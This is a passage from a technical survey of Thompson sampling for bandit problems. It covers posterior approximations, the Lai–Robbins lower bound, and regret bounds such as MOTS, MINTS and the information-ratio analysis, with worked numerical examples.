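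Some versions deliberately draw from a wider distribution than the posterior. In *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (2012), Agrawal and Goyal multiply the standard deviation of the draws by R√(9d ln(T/δ)), where d is the number of features, T is the number of rounds, R measures the noise and δ is the probability with which their regret bound may fail. With ten features, 10,000 rounds, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the factor is about 33. The extra width supports a bound for every problem, including those with non-Gaussian rewards, but it leads to far more exploration than sampling from the posterior itself.

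How wide should the prior be? Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026), in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, showed that for a prior with mean zero its spread enters Bayesian regret as an initial cost. Up to logarithmic factors, they bound the regret by

$$\sigma d\sqrt{T}+dr\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_0)},$$

where r is the largest length of an arm's feature vector and Tr(Σ<sub>0</sub>) is the sum of the prior variances of the coefficients. The second term doesn't grow with T. A typical earlier bound, d√(T(σ² + r²Tr(Σ<sub>0</sub>))), multiplies the spread by √T. With ten features, σ = r = 1, a prior variance of 100 for each coefficient and 10,000 rounds, the new expression is about 1,300 and the old one about 32,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

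The initial regret arises because each pull gives information about only one of d directions, and a poor choice adds about r√Tr(Σ<sub>0</sub>) to the regret while the coefficients are still unknown. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that for many priors no algorithm can avoid this initial regret. Their analysis assumes that the prior is correct, so a wide prior means that the coefficients really vary that much. It doesn't cover a learner whose prior is much wider or narrower than it should be.

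### Gaussian processes and neural networks

A linear model goes wrong if, say, medium-length headlines do best. A Gaussian process drops the straight line and assumes only that similar arms have similar values. It is a prior over whole reward functions, and a kernel k(x, x′) gives the prior covariance between the values of arms x and x′. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

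in which the length scale ℓ determines how far information spreads. Two arms at a distance of ℓ have a correlation of 0.61, and at 3ℓ it is 0.01.

If the learner has seen rewards y = (y<sub>1</sub>, ..., y<sub>t</sub>), the posterior mean and variance at any arm x are

$$\mu_t(x)=k_t(x)^\top(K_t+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma_t^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_t(x)^\top(K_t+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_t(x),$$

where k<sub>t</sub>(x) holds the covariances between x and the arms already pulled, and K<sub>t</sub> holds those among the pulled arms. Suppose the noise variance is 0.25 and the first reward is 1. The mean at that arm becomes 0.8, at a distance of ℓ it becomes 0.49, and at 3ℓ it is still about 0.01. If ℓ is too long, one bad result lowers the estimates of many arms that may be good. If it is too short, the learner is back to treating arms as unrelated.

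In each round, the learner draws a whole function from the posterior and pulls the arm where it is highest. With a continuous range of arms, the learner cannot draw that function exactly. In *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, Takeno and Iwazaki (2026) point to approximations based on random Fourier features, which replace the kernel with a finite set of random waves, but their analysis leaves out the approximation error. They also assume that the true reward function comes from a Gaussian process with the chosen kernel, so their guarantees do not cover a badly chosen ℓ.

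A neural network can learn from the rewards which arms are similar, so no one has to specify a kernel. Two arms count as similar if the network gives them similar internal features. One common version trains the network in the usual way and applies the linear model above to the features in its last layer. This makes the draw easy, but it treats the learned features as known. The features may be poor early on, when the network has seen few rewards, and the last layer's posterior doesn't account for this. Other versions model uncertainty about all the weights, which requires an approximation.

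### Ways to approximate a posterior

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centered on its peak. The covariance is the inverse of the curvature there, so a sharp peak gives a narrow Gaussian. For the Beta(8, 4) posterior, the approximation has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.145, compared with true values of 0.67 and 0.131. The approximation fails if an arm that started at the uniform prior has produced only failures, because the peak is then at zero, the edge of the possible range.

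A similar method is useful for logistic models, in which an arm with features x succeeds with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x<sup>⊤</sup>θ)) and the posterior has no simple form. *Variance-sensitive Thompson sampling for generalised linear bandits, revisited* (Perneczky, Abeille and Janz, 2026) draws from a widened Gaussian around a fitted estimate of θ. A pull with predicted success probability q adds q(1 − q)xx<sup>⊤</sup> to the inverse covariance before the widening. A pull with q = 0.5 therefore adds about 25 times as much as one with q = 0.01, so the draws narrow slowly when successes are rare. The regret bound requires a warm-up in which the learner pulls arms that cover the different feature directions. The paper also reports that two earlier proofs of such bounds were flawed.

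Ensemble sampling keeps several models and uses one, picked at random, in each round. Each model starts from its own draw from the prior and adds its own random noise to every reward it learns from. For a Gaussian mean with prior variance s² and noise variance τ², the value that one such model fits to a fixed set of n rewards has variance

$$\frac{1/s^2+n/\tau^2}{(1/s^2+n/\tau^2)^2}=\frac{1}{1/s^2+n/\tau^2},$$

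which is exactly the posterior variance. A single model is therefore as good as a posterior draw in this case. The weakness is that there are only a few of them. With five models, an arm that none of them ranks first has no chance of being pulled, even if its posterior probability of being best is 10 percent. Perturbed-history exploration, which *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (2025) describes alongside ensembles, adds noise to the past rewards instead of keeping separate models.

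Markov chain Monte Carlo methods take random steps that, after enough of them, produce draws from close to the posterior. The Langevin version repeats

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+h\,\nabla\log p(\theta\mid\text{data})+\sqrt{2h}\,\xi,$$

where h is a small step size and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient pulls θ toward the peak and the noise keeps it from settling there. Mazumdar and colleagues start each run from the previous round's draw, which is already close because one more reward barely moves the posterior. This allows them to use a fixed number of steps per round, and a fixed number of past rewards per step, while keeping regret logarithmic. Their proof needs a log-concave model, which has a single peak. The posterior of a neural network usually has many peaks, and the steps may stay near one of them.

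### How small errors become linear regret

An approximation can be accurate about the arms the learner pulls and still fail. *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) splits one round's regret in a way that shows why. Let f be the true reward function, g the sampled one, x* the best arm and x<sub>t</sub> the arm pulled. Then

$$f(x^*)-f(x_t)=[f(x^*)-g(x^*)]+[g(x^*)-g(x_t)]+[g(x_t)-f(x_t)].$$

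The middle term, g(x*) − g(x<sub>t</sub>), is never positive because x<sub>t</sub> maximizes g. With exact draws, f(x*) and g(x<sub>t</sub>) have the same distribution given the data, so the expected regret equals the expected error at the pulled arm, and new rewards reduce that error. With approximate draws, the learner may also underestimate the best arm, and new rewards won't correct that error unless the learner pulls that arm.

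Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke proved in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (2019) that a small posterior error in every round can still cause linear regret. They measure error with a family of divergences that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P, Q) = ∫ p log(p/q), in both directions. Π denotes the exact posterior and Q the approximation, and we assume arm 1 is better than arm 2 by Δ.

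One construction that explores too much forms Q by dividing the density of Π by a number c > 1 wherever arm 1 is better and moving the missing probability to where arm 2 is better. KL(Π, Q) is then at most log c, which can be tiny, but the learner pulls arm 2 with probability at least 1 − 1/c in every round, however much data it has. If log c = ε, the regret per round is at least Δ(1 − e<sup>−ε</sup>). For ε = 0.01 and Δ = 0.1, this is about ten lost successes in 10,000 rounds, so linear regret may be tolerable over a fixed horizon.

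Their other construction explores too little, which is more dangerous. Suppose arm 2 has a prior probability of 0.9 of being the better arm, and its rewards carry no information about the difference between the arms. If Q excludes every possibility in which arm 1 is better, KL(Q, Π) is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. The learner pulls arm 2 and faces the same posterior probability that arm 1 is better, and the same error, in the next round. If arm 1 is in fact better, the learner loses Δ every round.

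Forced exploration fixes this second failure. As in epsilon-greedy, the learner pulls a random arm with probability p<sub>t</sub> in round t. These probabilities must go to zero but have an infinite sum, as 1/t does. The random pulls then make the exact posterior concentrate on the best arm. If Q still gave a worse arm a fixed probability q while its exact posterior probability π went to zero, KL(Q, Π) would contain a term q log(q/π), which grows without limit. So if KL(Q, Π) stays bounded, even by a large constant, q must go to zero and regret becomes sublinear, though the theorem gives no rate.

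The repair does not work when only KL(Π, Q) is bounded. If Π gives arm 1 probability 1 and Q gives arm 2 probability q, the divergence is −log(1 − q), which is small when q is small. The bound therefore allows Q to keep the same small q however much data is collected.

Phan and colleagues' simulations agree with the theory. In a two-armed problem whose prior ranked the arms in the wrong order, they multiplied the posterior's standard deviation by 4.5 or by 0.3. Both changes raised regret over 100 rounds. Forced exploration lowered regret for the narrowed posterior but did not help the widened one. It also lowered regret for a five-model ensemble in a problem with 50 arms and 3,000 rounds, where they set p<sub>t</sub> to 50/t. This schedule makes about 255 random pulls, or five per arm, which is a modest number for protection against a narrow approximation. But it requires choosing an exploration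 schedule, which Thompson sampling had made unnecessary.

The alternative is a more accurate approximation. Mazumdar and colleagues give an example in which the error after n pulls of an arm is n<sup>−b</sup>, where the error is the largest difference between the probabilities that the exact and approximate posteriors give to any event. With b between 0 and 1, regret grows at least as fast as T<sup>1−b</sup>, so an error that shrinks like 1/√n can still produce regret of order √T. To keep regret logarithmic in this example, the error has to shrink about as fast as 1/n. Phan and colleagues leave open whether a learner without an exact posterior should use approximate Thompson sampling or a method that needs no posterior.

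### A prior on the best arm only

Wang (2026), in *MINTS*, proposes minimalist Thompson sampling (MINTS), a variant that needs a prior only on which arm is best, not on the arms' mean rewards. It still needs a likelihood, which specifies how probable the observed rewards are for given means.

For each arm j, the learner finds the means that fit the data best among all those that make j the best arm. The likelihood of the data under those means is the profile likelihood L̄(j). With a prior Q<sub>0</sub>, the learner pulls arm j with probability

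$$Q(j)=\frac{\bar L(j)\,Q_0(j)}{\sum_k\bar L(k)\,Q_0(k)}.$$

Take two arms with Gaussian noise of variance 1, equal prior probabilities, averages a<sub>1</sub> > a<sub>2</sub>, and n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> pulls. The data already favor arm 1. The best fit that makes arm 2 at least as good gives both arms the same mean, so

$$\frac{Q(2)}{Q(1)}=\exp\left(-\frac{(a_1-a_2)^2}{2(1/n_1+1/n_2)}\right).$$

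When arms 1 and 2 have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 after 100 pulls each, MINTS pulls arm 2 with probability 0.27, while ordinary Thompson sampling with a flat Gaussian prior pulls it with probability 0.08. MINTS explores more here because it compares the best case for each arm instead of averaging over all possibilities.

Its advantage is that it can easily use facts about the arms that are hard to write as a prior. For example, the learner may know that the mean rewards rise and then fall along an ordered list of arms, but not where the peak is. It then restricts each fit to means with that shape. Wang proves that regret divided by log T then approaches the sum of 2/Δ<sub>i</sub> over only the best arm's immediate neighbors. Without the restriction, the sum is over all the worse arms.

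Wang tested this on 12 arms with such a shape, using 100 runs of 20,000 rounds. The sum is about 60 over all the worse arms and 17 over the two neighbors. Among the algorithms that did not use the shape, ordinary Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, and MINTS was slightly ahead of UCB. Among the four methods that used it, MINTS had the most consistent results. The other three rely on a single estimate of which arm is best, and in some runs they followed a wrong estimate for a long time.

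MINTS has to solve one optimization problem per arm at each update, but the learner doesn't have to update every round. Wang advises against using MINTS when the arms are combinations of many parts, like routes through a road network, because there are too many arms to list. The regret theorems assume a uniform prior over the arms, so they don't show how much regret would increase if the prior confidently favored the wrong arm.

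## The regret guarantees and their proofs

Theorists have bounded the regret of Thompson sampling for a fixed problem as the horizon grows, for the worst problem at a given horizon, and on average over problems drawn from the prior. For a fixed problem, they have also proved a lower bound on the regret of any reasonable rule, which can be used to judge the upper bounds.

### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

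Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins, who had restated the bandit problem in 1952, proved this limit in 1985. It depends on how hard it is to tell two success probabilities apart. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this, and for success probabilities p and q it is

$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q)=p\,\bigl(\ln p-\ln q\bigr)+(1-p)\,\bigl(\ln(1-p)-\ln(1-q)\bigr).$$

The divergence kl(p, q) is zero when p = q and grows as p and q move apart. If an arm's true success probability is p, each pull adds an average of kl(p, q) to the log-likelihood ratio in favor of p over q.

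Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, state the limit for any rule whose regret, on every problem, grows more slowly than T<sup>α</sup> for every α between 0 and 1. For each worse arm i, such a rule must satisfy

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_i(T)]}{\ln T}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i,\mu^*)}.$$

The condition excludes rules that do well on some problems but badly on others. For example, a rule that always pulls arm 1 has no regret when arm 1 is best and linear regret otherwise.

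A rough argument for the logarithm compares the problem with a second one that differs only in that arm i succeeds slightly more often than μ*. In the second problem, a learner that stops pulling arm i after n pulls has linear regret. Results typical of the first problem occur in the second with probability about e<sup>−n kl(μ<sub>i</sub>, μ*)</sup>. To keep regret low in the second problem, the learner needs this probability to be at most about 1/T, so n must be at least about ln T/kl(μ<sub>i</sub>, μ*).

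Take the earlier example with means of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The divergences of the two worse arms from the best are 0.044 and 0.154, so the learner needs about 22.5 ln T pulls of the second arm and 6.5 ln T of the third. At T = 10,000 that comes to 207 and 60 pulls and a regret of about 33, whereas choosing at random would lose 1,000 successes. (The theorem concerns the limit of large T, so a rule can have lower regret than this at any particular horizon.)

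The number of pulls depends on the means as well as the gap between them. With means of 0.5 and 0.4 the gap is also 0.1, but the worse arm needs about 50 ln T pulls instead of 22.5 ln T, because rewards are noisier when the mean is near 0.5. For Gaussian rewards with variance σ², the divergence is Δ²/(2σ²) whatever the means are, so the minimum number of pulls is 2σ² ln T/Δ².

### Upper bounds that match it

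In the paper that introduced the coin-flip device, Agrawal and Goyal proved the first logarithmic bounds for Thompson sampling. For two arms the bound was of order ln T/Δ + 1/Δ³, and for K arms it was of order

$$\left(\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}\right)^2\ln T.$$

In the example with three arms the squared sum is 15,625, while the Lai–Robbins limit multiplies ln T by only 3.6.

Kaufmann and colleagues closed this gap for success-or-failure rewards and uniform priors. They proved that for every ε > 0,

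$$R(T)\le(1+\epsilon)\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{\Delta_i(\ln T+\ln\ln T)}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i,\mu^*)}+C,$$

where C depends on ε and the means but not on T. If we divide by ln T and let T grow, C and ln ln T no longer matter. Since ε can be as small as we like, Thompson sampling has the lowest possible regret in the long run. Agrawal and Goyal gave another proof in their 2013 paper, without the ln ln T and with a remainder of order K/ε², again treating the means as constants. Both proofs assume a single best arm, which costs nothing, because adding a second best arm can only reduce regret.

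The coin-flip device extends these bounds to any rewards between 0 and 1, but it discards information, so the bounds may no longer be the best possible.

A smaller ε makes the remainder larger. One of several terms that Kaufmann and colleagues add to the number of pulls of arm i is

$$\frac{(1+\epsilon/2)^2}{\epsilon^2\,\min\{\mu_i(1-\mu_i),\ \mu^*(1-\mu^*)\}^2}.$$

With means of 0.9 and 0.8 and ε = 0.1, this is about 13,600 pulls, so the theorem is informative only for long horizons.

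### Why the best arm gets enough pulls

The hard part of these proofs is showing that the learner pulls the best arm often enough. If the arm's first few results are bad, its posterior is low, so the learner rarely pulls it and rarely gets the data that would correct the posterior. The standard proof for UCB avoids this problem because the best arm's upper confidence bound is almost always above its true mean. But a Thompson draw for the best arm falls below the true mean about half the time, no matter how much data there is.

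Agrawal and Goyal instead work out how long the learner is likely to go without pulling the best arm. They label the best arm 1 and, for a worse arm i, choose thresholds x and y with μ<sub>i</sub> < x < y < μ<sub>1</sub>. They then sort the pulls of arm i by whether its average observed reward is above x and whether its posterior sample is above y.

Suppose first that arm i's observed average is above x. Since x is above the arm's true mean μ<sub>i</sub>, this becomes exponentially less likely as the arm is pulled more. The expected number of pulls of arm i made while its average is above x is therefore at most 1/kl(x, μ<sub>i</sub>) + 1, whatever the horizon.

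Now suppose that the average is at most x but the draw is above y. After n pulls of arm i, the probability of such a draw is at most e<sup>−n kl(x, y)</sup>. Once n exceeds ln T/kl(x, y), this bound is below 1/T, so the later rounds together add at most one expected pull. This case therefore accounts for at most ln T/kl(x, y) + 1 expected pulls.

In the remaining case both the average and the draw are low, and the learner can pull arm i only if arm 1's draw is low too. Let p be the probability, given the data so far, that arm 1's draw is above y. Look at the rounds in which arm i has the highest draw among the worse arms and that draw is at most y. The learner pulls arm 1 if its draw is above y, which has probability p, and can pull arm i only if arm 1's draw is at most y, which has probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so

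$$\Pr[\text{pull arm }i]\le\frac{1-p}{p}\,\Pr[\text{pull arm }1],$$

where both probabilities are for pulls with a low average and a low draw for arm i.

The value of p changes only when the learner pulls arm 1. Between one pull of arm 1 and the next, the expected number of pulls of arm i in this case is therefore at most 1/p − 1, which is also the average number of low draws before a high one. Write p<sub>k</sub> for the value of p after k pulls of arm 1. Adding up the three cases gives

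$$\mathbb{E}[N_i(T)]\le\frac{\ln T}{\mathrm{kl}(x,y)}+\frac{1}{\mathrm{kl}(x,\mu_i)}+2+\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{p_k}-1\right].$$

The last sum stays bounded as T grows. Suppose μ<sub>1</sub> is 0.9 and y is 0.5. Before any pulls of arm 1, its posterior is uniform and the average wait is one round. After one, two and three pulls, the average wait is 0.6, 0.37 and 0.23 rounds. Bad luck can make the wait much longer, since after k straight failures a draw above 0.5 takes 2<sup>k+1</sup> rounds on average. But k straight failures have probability 0.1<sup>k</sup>, so they add only 2 × 0.2<sup>k</sup> to the average, which shrinks quickly as k grows. With the Jeffreys prior for Gaussian rewards of unknown variance, the waits grow faster than the chance of bad luck shrinks, so the same comparison fails.

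Only the ln T term grows with the horizon. Moving x toward μ<sub>i</sub> and y toward μ<sub>1</sub> brings kl(x, y) as close as we like to kl(μ<sub>i</sub>, μ<sub>1</sub>), which gives the Lai–Robbins constant. Moving them closer also makes the other terms larger, so the remainder grows as ε shrinks.

Kaufmann and colleagues handle the best arm differently, by proving that for some b between 0 and 1, the expected number of rounds t in which the best arm has had at most t<sup>b</sup> pulls is finite. Suppose b were 1/2 and the best arm had had at most 100 pulls by round 10,000. Then the learner must at some point have gone at least 99 rounds in a row without pulling it. If there are only two arms, the worse arm gets about 50 pulls in the first half of that stretch, which makes its posterior narrow, and the best arm's posterior samples would have to stay below the worse arm's for another 50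 rounds. The probability of this falls fast enough with t for the sum over all rounds to be finite.

### Bounds for the worst problem

The regret can never exceed ΔT, so it is small when the gap Δ is tiny, but a bound of order ln T/Δ grows as Δ shrinks. A problem-independent bound avoids this by giving the same value for every problem with K arms and horizon T.

No rule can guarantee regret of lower order than √(KT). Suppose one arm is better than the others by √(K/T), and the learner pulls each arm about T/K times. The error in each arm's average reward is then about as large as the gap, so the learner can't reliably find the better arm. If it loses √(K/T) in a substantial share of the T rounds, its regret is of order √(KT).

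For Beta priors, Agrawal and Goyal proved a bound of order √(KT ln T), using the same three cases. They put x a third of the way from μ<sub>i</sub> to μ<sub>1</sub> and y two thirds of the way, which limits arm i to about ln T/Δ<sub>i</sub>² pulls and a regret of about ln T/Δ<sub>i</sub>. They then split the arms at a gap of g = √(K ln T/T). Arms with gaps smaller than g add at most gT = √(KT ln T) to the regret. Each other arm adds at most about ln T/g = √(T ln T/K), and there are fewer than K of them, so together they add at most about √(KT ln T).

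Agrawal and Goyal reduced the bound to order √(KT ln K) for Thompson sampling with Gaussian priors and proved that this version can do no better in the worst case. This limit arises because the learner compares the best arm's draw with the highest of many others. After T/K pulls of each arm, a draw has a standard deviation of √(K/T), and the highest of K draws is typically about √(2 ln K) standard deviations above its mean. If the best arm leads by less than this margin, some other arm usually has a higher draw. The learner can therefore lose about √(K ln K/T) per round for most of the horizon.

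For ten arms and 10,000 rounds, √(KT) is 316. Ignoring constants, the Beta bound is 3.0 times this and the Gaussian bound is 1.5 times this. Beta priors don't necessarily do worse, because the lower bound with ln K applies only to the Gaussian version.

The Gaussian guarantee also holds when the learner must choose many pulls before seeing any of their results. *Parallelizing Thompson Sampling* (2021) gives a version that groups the pulls into batches and still has regret of order √(KT ln K), using on the order of K ln T batches.

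### Removing the logarithm

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *MOTS*, changed the draws so that worst-case regret falls to order √(KT). Minimax optimal Thompson sampling (MOTS) draws from a Gaussian centered on the arm's average m, with variance 1/(ρn) after n pulls, where ρ is a constant between 1/2 and 1. If the draw is above

$$m+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{n}\max\left\{0,\ \ln\frac{T}{Kn}\right\}},$$

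the learner lowers it to that value. The constant α must be at least 4.

The cap tightens as an arm gets more pulls. With ten arms, 10,000 rounds, α = 4 and ρ = 0.9, it is 2.9 standard deviations above the arm's average reward after 100 pulls, 1.6 after 500, and exactly at the average from 1,000 pulls on. This prevents an arm with many pulls from being chosen because of one of the high draws that cause the ln K. The best arm faces the same cap, but after T/K pulls its average is usually within about √(K/T) of its true mean. An error of that size in every round would add only √(KT) to the total regret.

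The theorem assumes that rewards are 1-sub-Gaussian, meaning that large deviations from the mean are no more likely than under a Gaussian with variance 1. Rewards between 0 and 1 qualify. The learner must also know the horizon.

For a fixed problem with Gaussian rewards, the long-run regret of MOTS is 1/ρ times the Lai–Robbins minimum, so it may be up to twice as high. Jin and colleagues give two remedies. One raises ρ slowly toward 1 as the horizon grows, at the cost of a very small extra factor in the worst case, such as ln ln ln T. The other, MOTS-J, replaces the Gaussian with a distribution whose density is proportional to

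$$|x-m|\,e^{-n(x-m)^2/2}.$$

This density is zero at the average, so draws tend to be farther from it. For Gaussian rewards, MOTS-J has worst-case regret of order √(KT), and its asymptotic regret matches the Lai–Robbins constant.

| Version | Rewards | Worst-case regret, up to a constant | Lai–Robbins constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta priors | Between 0 and 1 | √(KT ln T) | Yes, for successes and failures |
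| Gaussian priors | Between 0 and 1 | √(KT ln K) | Yes, for Gaussian rewards |
| MOTS | Sub-Gaussian | √(KT) | Within a factor of 1/ρ |
| MOTS with rising ρ | Sub-Gaussian | √(KT) ln ln ln T | Yes |
| MOTS-J | Gaussian | √(KT) | Yes |

The table leaves out one-off costs such as the first pull of each arm.

For MINTS, the variant with a prior only on which arm is best, Wang proved a single bound that covers both easy and hard problems. Up to a constant and the regret from pulling each arm once, regret is at most the smaller of Σ ln T/Δ<sub>i</sub> and √(KT ln K). This holds for 1-sub-Gaussian rewards if the learner assumes a noise level σ greater than 1. Wang's proof of the exact Lai–Robbins constant sets σ to 1, so the two results apply to slightly different algorithms.

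### Bayesian regret under any prior

The bounds so far hold for every problem but only for particular priors. Bubeck and Liu's bound of 14√(KT) holds for any prior over rewards between 0 and 1, including one that makes the arms dependent. However, it bounds the regret averaged over that prior, and the learner must draw from the exact posterior. For some priors, every rule has a Bayesian regret of at least √(KT)/20, so only the constant can be improved.

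The proof relies on probability matching. Let B<sub>i</sub> be any number that the learner could calculate for arm i from the data so far. Given those data, the best arm a* and the pulled arm a<sub>t</sub> have the same distribution, so B has the same expected value at both. The expected regret in round t is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_{a^*}-\mu_{a_t}]=\mathbb{E}[\mu_{a^*}-B_{a^*}]+\mathbb{E}[B_{a_t}-\mu_{a_t}].$$

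Bubeck and Liu take B to be the upper confidence bound from a rule called MOSS, which has the same form as the cap in MOTS but with α = 1. The first term is large only if B underestimates the best arm, and it is at most 6√(K/T) per round, or 6√(KT) in total. The second term is large only if B overestimates the pulled arm. Further pulls correct the overestimate, so this term adds at most 7.6√(KT) over all rounds. The total is therefore at most 13.6√(KT). B is used only in the proof, so Thompson sampling gets the benefit of a good confidence bound without anyone having to design one.

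Some priors allow much lower regret. Suppose there are two arms, and the learner knows that their means are μ* and μ* − Δ but not which arm has which mean. Bubeck and Liu prove that Thompson sampling's regret is then at most Δ + 578/Δ at every horizon. Lai and Robbins's lower bound doesn't apply here, because its proof needs a second problem in which the best arm looks the same as before. In this setting the learner can tell which problem it faces from the best arm's results alone, so it doesn't have to keep testing the worse arm. The constant 578 is large because the proof is loose. An earlier algorithm for this setting has a bound of order 16/Δ, and Thompson sampling appeared to do better than it in a small simulation.

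### The information ratio

A bound that holds for any prior cannot show how much a good prior helps. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, proved one that depends on how uncertain the learner is about which arm is best. If arm i is best with prior probability α<sub>i</sub>, the entropy of the best arm's identity is

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i\ln\alpha_i.$$

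This is ln K if all arms are equally likely to be best and zero if the learner already knows the answer. Each result reduces the entropy on average. Write I<sub>t</sub> for the expected reduction from round t, given the data so far. The information ratio is

$$\Gamma_t=\frac{(\text{expected regret in round }t)^2}{I_t}.$$

If the ratio of squared expected regret to expected information gain is small, the learner has a large expected regret only when the pull is expected to reveal a lot about which arm is best. Suppose one arm succeeds 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The first pull has an expected regret of 0.1. It reduces the entropy of the best arm's identity by an average of 0.020, from 0.693, so the ratio is 0.1²/0.020, or about 0.5.

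The total reduction can't exceed H, because entropy is never negative. If the ratio is never above some number Γ, the expected regret in round t is at most √(Γ I<sub>t</sub>). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\Gamma I_t}\right]\le\sqrt{\Gamma T\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}I_t\right]}\le\sqrt{\Gamma HT}.$$

The remaining step is to bound the ratio. Let α<sub>i</sub> now be the posterior probability that arm i is best, and let δ<sub>i</sub> be the amount by which arm i's expected reward would rise if the learner found out that arm i was best. Since the learner pulls arm i with probability α<sub>i</sub>, its expected regret in the round is Σα<sub>i</sub>δ<sub>i</sub>.

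The information gained is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences. For each pair of arms i and j, the divergence compares the rewards expected from arm i if j is best with those expected from arm i overall, and its weight is α<sub>i</sub>α<sub>j</sub>. No divergence is negative, so dropping every pair except i = j can only lower the total. If rewards lie in an interval of length 1, Pinsker's inequality makes each remaining divergence at least 2δ<sub>i</sub>², so I<sub>t</sub> is at least 2Σα<sub>i</sub>²δ<sub>i</sub>². Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the regret gives

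$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i\delta_i\right)^2\le K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i^2\delta_i^2\le\frac{K}{2}I_t.$$

The ratio is therefore at most K/2, and Bayesian regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{KHT}{2}}.$$

Russo and Van Roy's bound can grow faster with K than Bubeck and Liu's, since H can be as large as ln K, but its constant is so much smaller that it is tighter unless ln K exceeds 392. For 100 arms and 10,000 rounds, Bubeck and Liu's bound is 14,000, which is more than the number of rounds. Russo and Van Roy's is about 1,500 if all arms are equally likely to be best, and about 630 if one arm has a 90 percent chance of being best and the others share the rest equally. These figures assume that the prior is correct.

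The same proof works when one result is informative about many options, because only the bound on the ratio changes. Suppose a learner repeatedly funds 10 of 20 projects and receives the average return of the 10. Treating the 184,756 possible choices as unrelated arms gives a regret bound of about 1,058√T. But the average return is a linear function of 20 unknown values. Russo and Van Roy show that for linear rewards with d unknown coefficients, the ratio is at most d/2, which reduces the bound to 11√T. If the learner also sees the return of each funded project, and the projects are independent, the bound is 1.1√T. To benefit from the extra information, Thompson sampling only has to include it in the posterior.

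The entropy term weakens the regret bound when there are many similar options, because identifying the exact best one may take a lot of information even though many others are almost as good. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) addresses this by measuring how much the learner finds out about a coarse version of the unknown parameters. Learning that version takes far less information and is still enough for low regret.

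### Linear bandits and the widened posterior

For a linear bandit with d features and finitely many arms, the d/2 bound on the ratio implies that the Bayesian regret is at most √(dHT/2). Russo and Van Roy extend this to infinitely many arms by grouping similar ones, which gives regret of order d√(T ln T) in the worst case.

Zhu and colleagues' bound for Gaussian priors and noise is also of order d√T, plus the initial regret from a wide prior. Its constants and logarithms make it much larger than the simplified expression. In the example with ten features, a prior variance of 100 per coefficient and 10,000 rounds, the simplified expression gave about 1,300, but the full bound is about 39,000. The width of the prior also affects the part that grows with √T, but only through the square root of a logarithm.

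Bounds that hold for every fixed vector of coefficients are larger. Agrawal and Goyal's paper on linear payoffs proved a bound of order d<sup>1.5</sup>√T, up to logarithms, for the version that widens the posterior. The extra √d comes from the widening, which the proof uses to make sure the learner doesn't underestimate the best arm for too long.

With d coefficients, the true vector is typically about √d posterior standard deviations from the posterior mean. In an unlucky case, the whole error lies in the direction of the best arm, whose estimated value is then √d standard deviations too low. A draw from the ordinary posterior is high enough to offset this error with a probability of about 1 in 1,300 when d is 10 and 1 in 46 million when d is 30. Meanwhile, the learner may pull other arms that provide little information in that direction, so the error remains. If the draws are √d times wider,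 a draw only has to be one of the wider standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of 16 percent for any d.

A Bayesian proof doesn't need this correction. Averaged over the prior, the true coefficients have the same distribution as a draw from the posterior, so the draws are high enough as often as the proof requires. Unlucky cases still occur, but they carry little weight in the average.

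Widening makes all the draws less accurate. An ordinary draw is typically about √d standard deviations from the true vector, while a widened one is about d away. The standard deviations of the pulled arms' values total about √(dT) over T rounds, because each pull reduces the uncertainty in its own direction. Multiplying the two gives √d × √(dT) = d√T for ordinary draws and d × √(dT) = d<sup>1.5</sup>√T for widened ones.

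Perneczky and colleagues' 2026 bound for generalised linear bandits, which include logistic models, has the same dependence on d. With their choice of width, the best arm's drawn value is at least its true value in about a third or more of the rounds after the warm-up, provided the usual confidence bounds hold. The main term of the bound is also proportional to the standard deviation of the best arm's reward. If the best arm succeeds only 1 percent of the time, this term is about a fifth of what it would be at 50 percent. Whether a similar bound holds without the warm-up is still open.

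### How many pulls each arm actually gets

Expected regret depends on the average number of pulls of each arm over many runs, which doesn't show what a typical run looks like. In *Thompson Sampling*, Han (2026) worked out what a typical run looks like for the Gaussian version with a fixed number of arms. The reward noise need not be Gaussian, as long as it is independent between rounds and has a known, finite variance σ².

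For a worse arm with gap Δ, the number of pulls divided by 2σ² ln T/Δ² converges in probability to 1. In almost every long run, the number of pulls is therefore close to the Lai–Robbins minimum for Gaussian rewards.

The reason is fairly simple. After n pulls, the arm's draws have a standard deviation of about σ/√n, and they must exceed its mean by about Δ to beat the best arm. The learner keeps returning to the arm until the probability of such a draw falls to around 1/T. If z is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability 1/T, this happens when

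$$n\approx\frac{\sigma^2z^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

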